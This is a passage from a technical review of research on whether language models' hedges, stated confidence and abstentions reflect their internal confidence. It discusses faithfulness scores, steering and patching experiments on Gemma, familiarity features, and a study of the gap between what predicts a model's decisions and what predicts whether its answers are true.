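In the 2024 experiments, five Gemini and GPT models answered factual questions from two collections. With a plain prompt they scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they never hedged, even when they gave conflicting answers to the same question. When the prompt told them to hedge if unsure, most improved only slightly. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one collection. Even for the best combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence.

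*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with a plain prompt and from 0.50 to 0.62 when the prompt could also ask them to express uncertainty. The second range is biased upward because it uses the best-scoring of five prompts for each model and dataset. Across datasets and prompts, average decisiveness was significantly correlated with average confidence in only two of the 16 models.

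Some of this weakness may come from the measurements. Liu and colleagues compared the 2024 method of rating decisiveness with people's ratings of the same hedges and found a correlation of only 0.21. Their own method reached 0.67, which is still quite noisy.

Newer models do somewhat better. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports cMFG* scores of 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with prompts designed to improve hedging. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and concludes that their wording is weakly aligned with their confidence. But a model that hedged every answer equally could score higher, so these scores don't establish even a weak link. Two 8-billion-parameter models that the researchers had trained to report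 their confidence scored 0.83 and 0.84, which is harder to achieve with uniform hedging.

### Whether models have their own meaning for "probably"

A model might use hedges consistently but not as people do. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 90% and "probably" whenever it was about 60%, it would mislead readers, but its choice of words would still depend on its confidence.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such private vocabularies in 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated the average sampling confidence for each hedge across the sentences that contained it. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

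The averages for different hedges were close together. Their standard deviation within a dataset was 8% of their mean for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at most 29% for any model. Liu and Cohan argue that uniform confidence doesn't explain this, because the models' confidence on most tasks ranged from about 0 to 1. But a few unsure answers are enough to produce that range, and if a model is confident of nearly everything else, even well-chosen hedges may have similar averages.

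The meaning of a hedge also changed from task to task. Predicting the model's confidence from a hedge's average confidence gave a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. In several models, the same hedge accompanied higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. A model that says "probably" out of habit would show the same pattern, because its confidence is higher on easy questions whatever words it uses.

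Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of the agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, which makes it weaker evidence of a private vocabulary. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Many models therefore seem to distinguish roughly between sure and unsure, but lack a reliable scale of words between the two.

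Liu and Cohan also tried telling four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty. Prompts of this kind raise faithfulness scores, but here they brought the hedges' averages even closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of these averages fell from 29% to 13% of the mean. Some of the improvement in faithfulness may therefore come from models hedging more overall, without choosing their hedges more carefully.

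How sure a model sounds can also depend on the tone of the conversation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings' correlation with answer probability on individual questions averaged only 0.135, partly because many ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened the correlation. Tone may affect hedges differently from numerical ratings, but an experimenter comparing hedging across conversations should keep the tone the same.

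### When a user says the answer is wrong

A user can also test a model's confidence by disagreeing with it. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief is harder to give up. If so, the model should change an answer it is 60% confident in more readily than one it is 95% confident in.

Suppose a user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection should lower the model's confidence from $c$ to

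$$\frac{0.2c}{0.2c + 0.8(1-c)}.$$

The user's objection lowers a confidence of 95% to about 83%, and 60% to about 27%. On a yes-or-no question, the model should keep the answer that started at 95% and change the one that started at 60%. When there are many possible answers, it might reasonably keep both, because 27% may still be higher than its confidence in any other answer. If the user objects to every answer, the objection isn't evidence, and the model should change neither its answers nor its confidence.

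Pal and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, using the same seven models as in the betting and search tests. Each model answered a question about computer code, obscure facts, graduate-level science or school mathematics. The researchers then replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer. They measured its confidence in the first answer separately, using answer probability for all seven models and sampling confidence for the three open ones.

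The models had no information about how reliable the user was, so there was no correct rate of giving in. As in the search test, Pal and colleagues measured a rank correlation, this time between confidence and the share of answers a model kept. The correlations were generally positive but moderate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent, while the two Gemini models did no better than the open ones. Gemma and Llama were about equally consistent when confidence was measured by sampling, but Gemma was much more consistent when it was measured by answer probability.

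For sampling confidence, a positive correlation might appear even if the model never weighed the user's objection against its confidence. If the model simply answered again from scratch after the challenge, it would keep about 60% of the answers with a sampling confidence of 60% and about 95% of those with a sampling confidence of 95%. A neutral request to answer again, like the one in Ackerman's Second Chance Game, would show how much of the effect comes from answering again.

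This explanation is less convincing if the model can see its first answer and tends to repeat it. A high rank correlation also doesn't show how large the effect of confidence is, so it can occur even when the model has a strong general tendency to agree with the user.

### Whether a hedge is an act or a report

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues treat hedging as a way of acting on uncertainty, because in a conversation the appropriate action is to communicate it. This view has some merit, since a model can hedge without being asked how sure it is, and the hedge may lead the user to check the answer. But users often learn little more from "probably" than from "60%". If Model B added "probably" to all its 60% answers, and still never declined, searched or asked, it would only be stating its confidence in words instead of as a number.

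A suitable hedge may not come from the model's uncertainty. The same paper warns that models could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites finished answers so that the hedges match a separately corrected confidence estimate. The user then gets well-hedged answers whether or not the original model used its uncertainty.

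Changing the stakes can help to separate an act from a report. A report of confidence should stay the same when mistakes become more costly, but an act should change if a different choice now has the higher expected score. Suppose a plain answer scores 1 if right and loses 4 if wrong, a hedged answer gains or loses 0.5, and declining scores 0. The expected scores are:

| Confidence | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Declining |
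|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

The model should hedge at 60% and answer plainly at 95%. If the penalty for a plain wrong answer falls to 0.5, a plain answer at 60% has an expected score of 0.4, so the model should drop the hedge even though its confidence hasn't changed. If it does, its choice of wording meets the stakes condition, as a decision to decline would. But its faithfulness score will fall, because the measure rewards wording that depends only on confidence. The faithfulness studies therefore test hedges as reports of confidence, and a model could score perfectly on them without using its confidence for anything else.

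The same doubt should affect the model's other choices. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) has a suitable design for checking this. It uses short stories in which the evidence either settles a yes-or-no question or leaves it open, and compares three signs of doubt: writing "might" instead of "is", saying "I don't know", and giving a low certainty score. If removing the evidence made a model write "might" but never made it say "I don't know" when that was the better choice, its doubt would affect only a narrow range of its behaviour.

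A hedge could also affect what the model does later, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues from. After writing "I think Obama was born in 1961", a model that uses its doubt should also hedge when it works out his age, or look up the date before entering it on a form. An experimenter could test whether the hedge itself contributes by deleting "I think" from a copy of the conversation and comparing what the model does next in each version. If the model continues both in the same way, the hedge described its uncertainty without affecting what came next, though the uncertainty itself may still have influenced both continuations.

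Pal and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a written report can have such an effect. When they told the three open models to add a percentage confidence to their first answer, the models' consistency under challenge rose by 0.19 when measured with sampling confidence, but by only 0.01 when measured with answer probability. The models may have used the percentage when deciding whether to give in, but some of the 0.19 rise could come from any extra instruction in the prompt, since asking for succinct answers raised consistency by 0.10 on the same measure. Changing the written percentage from 60% to 95% while keeping the rest of the conversation the same would show whether the number itself makes a model keep its answer.

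## Changing the internal confidence signal and watching the behaviour

Editing a written percentage tests only the uncertainty that a model states. A model may also be uncertain without saying so, and an experimenter has to change the model's activations to find out whether that uncertainty affects its behaviour.

A correlation between low confidence and declining to answer doesn't show that the system uses its confidence signal, because something the experimenter hasn't measured could cause both. If the experimenter keeps the question the same and intervenes only to raise the signal, any drop in how often the system declines must come from the intervention. The hard part is showing that the intervention changed nothing except confidence.

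### Steering and patching

As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Many properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in the list, meaning particular patterns of higher and lower numbers.

To *steer* a model, the experimenter runs it on two contrasting sets of examples, such as questions it is sure about and questions it is unsure about, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting one set's average from the other's gives a steering vector $v$. The experimenter then gives the model new questions and adds a multiple of the vector at that layer:

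$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The later layers use $h'$ instead of $h$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the "sure" examples and a negative one towards the "unsure" examples.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. The experimenter might ask about a famous singer and store the activations, then ask the same question about an invented singer and swap in one stored activation. Let $D$ be the model's score for one reply minus its score for another. The patch closes this share of the gap between the runs:

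$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{invented}}}{D_{\text{famous}} - D_{\text{invented}}}.$$

A value of 1 means this single activation is enough to restore the first run's result. Repeating the swap at different layers and tokens shows which ones hold the important information.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with *features*, directions that seem to represent recognizable concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The model must therefore have worked out the state on the way to the answer, although the researchers think it also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

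The answer "Sacramento" is convincing evidence because few other changes to the model would have produced it. In experiments on confidence, the prediction is usually only that the model will decline to answer more or less often. Many changes could cause that, including one that merely confuses the model.

### Steering Gemma

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, using the careful prompt and the fifth option to decline. To build the vector, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by the margin

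$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5,$$

where $C_i$ is the calibrated probability of option $i$. They chose 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones. On the high-margin questions, Gemma gave its best answer 64% on average and declining 12%. On the low-margin questions, the figures were 29% and 27%. The difference between the average activations, taken at the last token before the answer, became the steering vector. They scaled it to 3% of the usual size of the activations and multiplied it by up to 2.

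Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of 500 other questions. It declined 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence, averaged over steering at layers 30 to 40. Since the questions were the same each time, their wording and difficulty can't explain the change.

However, about half of the answers that steering suppressed were right. Between the strongest push towards high confidence and the strongest push towards low confidence, right answers fell from about 50% of all questions to 20%, and wrong answers from about 43% to 14%. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

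Kumaran and colleagues next used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They considered two such quantities. One was the change in $m$, which they interpret as confidence moving from declining to the best answer. The other was a change in the decision rule, meaning how much more or less likely Gemma became to decline at the same confidence in its best answer.

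The strength of each path is the effect of steering on the intermediate quantity multiplied by that quantity's effect on the log-odds of declining. One unit of steering raised $m$ by about 0.11, and a rise of 1 in $m$ lowered the log-odds by 5.15. Using unrounded values, the product is −0.55, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. The changed decision rule accounted for 26%, and the analysis also left a direct effect of −0.32, or 39%. These shares add up to more than 100%, which can happen because the analysis uses a logistic curve.

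### Confidence or willingness to answer

The margin $m$ includes the probability of declining as well as Gemma's confidence in its answer. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it declined whenever $m$ was negative. The steering vector therefore separates questions on which Gemma nearly declined from those on which it was far from declining. A vector that represented only a tendency to choose option 5 could have had the same effect.

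Suppose Gemma assigns 40% probability to its best answer and 30% to declining, and steering changes these to 32% and 42%. Steering may have lowered Gemma's confidence in the answer, which made it more likely to decline. Or it may have increased Gemma's tendency to decline directly, which left less probability for the answers. Both explanations fit the same numbers. Across the experiment, the changes in the two probabilities had a correlation of −0.89, but this is partly because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

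The mediation analysis can't separate these explanations either. Any intervention that makes Gemma switch between answering and declining has to change the sign of $m$, whether it works through confidence, caution or a preference for the digit 5, so it is unsurprising that the change in $m$ carried most of the effect.

The controls do address some other objections. The researchers used only correct answers, so the vector doesn't contrast right answers with wrong ones. They also balanced the positions of the chosen answers, so the vector shouldn't favour option 2 over option 3. Steering might have a stronger effect on easy questions, which might also lead to less declining. When Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the share passing through $m$ was 71.0% using GPT-4o's accuracy and 70.5% using Gemma's own. But none of these controls separates being unsure from being inclined to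 decline.

They built the vector with option 5 present because they wanted the confidence signal as it operates during the decision. That is reasonable, but a vector from the first run, where Gemma could not decline, would be a cleaner test. The activations just before the answer in that run contained the necessary information, since probes on them explained 58% of the variation in calibrated answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. If a vector built from either measure also changed how often Gemma declined, a preference for option 5 would be a much less likely explanation.

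A vector's label is weak evidence of what it represents, even when researchers choose the examples carefully. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector to make a small Gemma model favour correct answers to questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured the correct answer when the model already gave it more probability, but otherwise favoured the wrong one, so it seems to have strengthened whichever answer was leading. This can't be what happened in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, because strengthening the leading answer would have made Gemma decline more firmly wherever option 5 was ahead.

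### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals without relying on when a model declined to answer. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

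These features came from the base model, which had not been trained to chat, but they also affected refusals in the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the known-name feature made it refuse slightly less often and sometimes invent facts about people who don't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

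The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the unknown-name feature, and refusals fell sharply. Removing the feature gives better evidence than steering that the model normally relies on it, because steering only shows what happens when the feature is artificially strong.

Ferrando and colleagues used patching to find the *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) that fetch facts about a name. These heads attended less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too. The feature may therefore cause refusals partly by stopping the model from retrieving the facts. If so, steering first changes the information the model has for answering, and its uncertainty about the answer comes later.

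The same features also influenced what the model said about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, the unknown-name feature moved its reply slightly towards "no" and the known-name feature moved it slightly towards "yes". The features therefore have a somewhat broader role than if they affected only refusals.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. The researchers suggest that many invented answers result from this suppression occurring when it shouldn't, which may happen when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the requested fact. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successful cases, so the finding doesn't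 show how often the mechanism operates.

Recognizing a name is also different from having a credence in an answer. Someone may know who Michael Jordan is and still be unsure where he went to primary school. A model that relied only on familiarity would be as ready to name the school as his sport. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that models' internal states reflect patterns of recalling knowledge and do not encode whether an answer is true. A familiarity signal could still guide refusals, but it would be only one input to a credence.

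### From an effect to a role

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They trained probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models distinguished true statements from false ones well. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which they count as evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate, but probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some functionalist accounts of belief.

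These results are encouraging for the view that models have beliefs, but they don't show that the models have degrees of confidence. An effect on behaviour also doesn't show that a representation plays the role of a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies the same conditions to emotion-like states in models, describes such an effect as a weak, "role-neutral" form of use.

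According to Herrmann and Levinstein, one sign of the right role is that correcting a model's false beliefs should generally make it better at its tasks, whatever they are. To test this for confidence, an experimenter could lower the signal on questions where the model is overconfident, raise it where the model is underconfident, and check whether its decisions improve. Kumaran and colleagues shifted the signal in the same direction on every question, so their experiment doesn't test this.

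Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, came somewhat closer by comparing how steering affected confident and uncertain mistakes. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions and collected one main answer and five further samples for each. They counted a mistake only if none of the six answers was right. It was confident if at least four of the five samples repeated the main answer, and uncertain if at most two did. The steering vector was the average activation on questions where none of the six answers was right, minus the average on the other questions.

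The table shows how much steering raised abstention, in percentage points. The random direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount as the steering vector.

| Model | Uncertain mistakes | Confident mistakes | Right answers | Uncertain mistakes, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

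The vector had a far larger effect than a random push, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. But the vector has a similar flaw to Kumaran and colleagues' vector. The models had declined 68% to 92% of the questions with no right answer, so the vector mainly separated questions a model would decline from questions it would answer correctly.

The contrast between uncertain and confident mistakes doesn't show that the vector represents confidence either. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of declining on every question. A 50% chance of declining becomes 73%, while a 2% chance becomes only 5%. A general push towards caution would therefore affect the uncertain answers most. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes a compatible account, in which steering changes how probable a model considers some hidden concept before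 it considers the prompt. Here, steering might make it more probable that the speaker is cautious, without changing how likely any answer is to be right. Sadeghi and Becker found that stronger random pushes also moved uncertain mistakes much more than confident ones.

They also tried steering only the questions that a probe had flagged as unlikely to get a right answer. For the same loss of right answers, this turned more of the uncertain mistakes into abstentions than steering every question did: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. Because the researchers' probe chose the questions, this improvement doesn't show that the models themselves use the information the probe used.

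### Information that the output does not reflect

A probe can also find information that seems to have no effect on a model's answers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Llama and Qwen models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, such as a number that was too high by one or ten times too large. In all five versions they tested, a probe distinguished conversations with an error from those without one almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98.

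The models' replies showed almost no sign of this. The four versions without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 replies each, and the reasoning version hedged in 1% to 2% of its replies. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the scores were at two extreme values, and replies with either value were wrong about equally often. The probe's score also did not predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

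The probe may have detected only that a number looked out of place, so its accuracy doesn't show that the models knew about the error and didn't report it. Most of that accuracy was already present after the model's first layer, which seems too early for the model to have checked the arithmetic. The probe hadn't just memorized particular mistakes, though, because it also detected kinds of error that were missing from its training examples, with an AUROC above 0.91.

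Goel and colleagues say that the information can be decoded, but do not claim that it has or lacks a causal role. When they had the model redo the suspect step, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of cases instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve. They take this as evidence that the signal isn't the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But redoing the step changes the text as well as the signal, so we still don't know what would happen if only the signal changed.

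### Whether the model normally relies on the direction

Steering a model along a direction may change its behaviour even if that direction plays little part when the model runs normally. This is the main objection to treating steering as evidence that the model uses the direction.

The size of the push matters. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the activations themselves, while Kumaran and colleagues' largest push was only about 6% of the activations' size. But even 6% may be unnatural if the activations normally vary much less than that in the vector's direction. The later layers would then receive a combination of values that never occurred in training, and their response might reveal little about how they usually work. Lindsey and colleagues noticed a possible sign of this. When they replaced Texas with a place that wasn't an American state, they needed a stronger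 push to change the answer.

The best direction for reading a concept from a model's activations may be a poor one for changing it. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. But steering along the probes' directions moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, with the same side effects. So if steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still be using the same information in another direction.

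A stronger test would keep the signal within its normal range. Let $\hat{v}$ be the confidence direction, scaled to length 1, and let $t$ be the value the experimenter wants the signal to have. The experimenter can set it with

$$h' = h + (t - \hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v},$$

which leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Setting $t$ to its average on every question removes the differences between questions without removing the signal altogether. If the model relies on the direction, its declining should then depend less on its earlier confidence, and it should behave more like Model B.

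The experimenter could also raise $t$ from its usual value at 40% confidence to its usual value at 50%. In Kumaran and colleagues' unsteered experiment, Gemma's odds of declining fell by about 43% for each ten-point rise in confidence, after adjustment for difficulty. If changing $t$ lowered the odds by a similar amount, this direction could account for most of the relationship between confidence and declining. If it lowered them by only 5%, the direction could influence Gemma's decisions, but those decisions would normally depend mostly on something else.

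## Checking whether the signal that guides behaviour also tracks truth

A confidence signal could guide everything a model does and still poorly predict whether its answers are right. For example, a model might give answers that contain a familiar name and withhold the rest, regardless of how likely each answer is to be true.

Kumaran and colleagues found a hint of this problem. Their models' stated confidence was a worse guide to correctness than answer probability, but it helped to predict when the models would decline to answer. They suggested that stated confidence comes partly from a separate evaluation of the finished answer, which might detect errors that answer probability misses. In June 2026 Dharshan Kumaran, who led that work, published a follow-up that tested what information stated confidence adds to answer probability.

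### The decision-truth gap

In the follow-up, a model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees its answer and rates its confidence, either on the earlier study's ten-step scale or as a number from 0 to 100. In another call, it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or abstain. Kumaran can then compare how well the same rating predicts two things: whether the answer was right, and whether the model committed to it. The difference is the *decision-truth gap*:

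$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

A positive gap means that the signal predicts the model's decision better than it predicts the truth.

Kumaran tested eight models, counting Qwen 3 235B twice because it ran both with and without reasoning. The four without reasoning answered SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, which has mostly scientific questions with ten options each. The four with reasoning also answered HLE and the hardest questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test.

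The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating scale. Answer probability was available in 23 combinations, and its average gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The table shows the AUROCs for the models without reasoning, using the ten-step scale. The last row averages the rows above it.

| Model and benchmark | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Answer probability: correctness | Answer probability: decision |
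|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
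| Average | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

On average, stated confidence and answer probability predicted the decision about equally well. Stated confidence has the larger gap because it was much worse at predicting correctness. The average gap for answer probability was near zero, but on SimpleQA it was 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemma 3, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

The wording of the decision prompt might have contributed to the gap. The standard prompt repeated the earlier study's false warning that some questions had no correct option, so a model might have abstained because it doubted the question rather than its own answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows that these two kinds of doubt can vary separately. In five small and medium-sized models, answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but hardly distinguished questions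 the model got wrong from questions that had no answer.

Kumaran repeated the test without the warning. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap was still larger for stated confidence than for answer probability in all eight combinations, so the warning doesn't explain that difference.

### Two models with the same gap

A positive gap doesn't show that stated confidence contains something besides an estimate of truth, as Model A illustrates. Model A answered every question where its stated confidence was 95% and declined every question where it was 60%, so its confidence has an AUROC of 1 for the decision. Its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.75 for correctness, so the gap is 0.25.

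Yet A's confidence is just a calibrated estimate of truth. It predicts A's decisions better than it predicts correctness because the decisions depend entirely on confidence, while the correctness of an answer held with 60% confidence also depends on facts that A doesn't know. Kumaran considers a noisy version of this possibility, where stated confidence is an imperfect estimate of truth and the model commits whenever that confidence is high enough. We can call this the *threshold account*.

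On the *readiness account*, stated confidence combines an estimate of truth with a separate readiness to commit that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Suppose Model C's evidence makes its answer certain to be right on 110 questions and 50% likely to be right on the other 90. Its readiness to commit is low for some well-supported answers and high for some poorly supported ones.

| Chance of being right, given the evidence | Readiness | Questions | Right | Stated confidence | Decision |
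|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ready | 90 | 90 | 95% | commits |
| 100% | Reluctant | 20 | 20 | 60% | abstains |
| 50% | Ready | 10 | 5 | 95% | commits |
| 50% | Reluctant | 80 | 40 | 60% | abstains |

C states 95% confidence on 100 questions and gets 95 right, and states 60% on the other 100 and gets 60 right. Its stated confidence is as well calibrated as A's, and its gap is also 0.25. Someone who saw only the models' ratings, answers and decisions could not tell A from C.

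The difference appears when we hold the evidence fixed. Among the 90 questions where Model C's evidence makes its answer 50% likely to be right, it commits whenever it states 95% confidence and abstains whenever it states 60%, but it is right half the time in both groups. Within these questions, its stated confidence predicts whether it commits but not whether its answer is right. Model A's stated confidence always matches its evidence, so holding the evidence fixed also fixes the confidence.

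### Taking out the evidence

Kumaran used calibrated answer probability as a stand-in for a real model's evidence, which he couldn't observe. He fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from answer probability, then subtracted the predicted confidence from the stated confidence for each answer. The remainder should be noise that predicts neither correctness nor the decision if the threshold account is right, but should predict only the decision if the readiness account is right.

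For the ten-step ratings of the four models without reasoning, the part of stated confidence left after removing answer probability predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from answer probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). These results favour the readiness account and count against the earlier suggestion that stated confidence detects errors that answer probability misses.

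In several combinations the remainder's AUROC for correctness was well below 0.5, so answers with a lower remainder were more often right. Kumaran considers this strong evidence against the threshold account, but the method alone could produce this result. Models give many answers the same rating. Among answers with the same rating, the subtraction leaves the largest remainder where answer probability is lowest, which is where wrong answers are most common.

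Gemma 4 is an extreme case of this effect. It rated its confidence as 100 on 98.6% of its valid MMLU-Pro replies, so its ratings contained almost no information. The remainder still had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, close to the 0.205 that answer probability would have scored with its order reversed.

The same effect lowers the remainder's AUROC for the decision, so it can't explain the positive result for the decision. Regressions that combined both kinds of rating with answer probability also avoid the problem. In these, the ten-step ratings alone accounted for 0.2% to 12.7% of what the three signals explained about correctness, compared with 42% to 87% for answer probability. So even if the reversal isn't sound, the conclusion that stated confidence adds little information about whether an answer is correct seems to be.

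Another possible explanation is that the prompts for the confidence rating and the decision both included the model's earlier answer, whereas answer probability came from the original question. The ratings and decisions may be related simply because both are responses to that answer.

In the reasoning models, answer probability is a much poorer stand-in for evidence because it is usually close to 100% by the time the reasoning ends. Kumaran therefore usually stopped the reasoning 95% of the way through and measured the probabilities there. Stated confidence still predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of the seven combinations where he could compare the two.

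Stated confidence still had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark. It kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the decision after Kumaran removed correctness and answer probability from it. But removing a poor measure of evidence leaves most of the evidence in place, so this result can't rule out the threshold account. For example, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for the decision, as we would expect if the model applied a sharp threshold to a reasonably good estimate of truth.

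### Readiness inside Gemma

Kumaran also looked for readiness inside Gemma 4, at the token just after its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* had found by steering and patching that a similar position in Gemma 3 helps produce stated confidence. Kumaran trained one probe on Gemma 4's activations at this token to predict whether the answer was right, and another to predict whether the model would later abstain. At that point, the model had not yet been given the option to abstain.

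The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than the two ratings and answer probability together. The correctness probe reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before Gemma answered, the decision probe reached 0.68. Most of the signal therefore appeared after the answer, so it can't come only from how hard the question looked.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 doesn't settle which account is right. Gemma computes its own decision, but whether its answer is correct depends on facts it may not have learned. A perfect probe on Model A would predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1, but correctness with at most 0.75 if A had no other evidence.

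The two probes' directions are more informative. They were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01, whereas the threshold account suggests they should overlap. But Gemma 4 abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, so its decisions to abstain had little to do with correctness. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to right angles.

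*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that Miao and Ungar also found nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence. Tran's own experiment suggests that even a probe trained on correctness may not keep measuring it. Tran trained such a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then asked the model to answer again. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's correctness score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The result replicated in a version of the test with Llama 3 8B, but not on new questions in four other models.

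Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 to test whether readiness affects its decisions. He built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence, and another from answers with high and low answer probability. Both came from runs in which Gemma could not abstain, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment.

The two vectors partly overlapped, so he removed the shared direction from the stated-confidence vector $v_s$:

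$$v_s' = v_s - (v_s \cdot \hat{v}_a)\,\hat{v}_a,$$

where $\hat{v}_a$ is the answer-probability vector scaled to length 1. When he steered Gemma along $v_s'$ towards low confidence, it abstained more often on 200 other questions. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma seldom abstained anyway.

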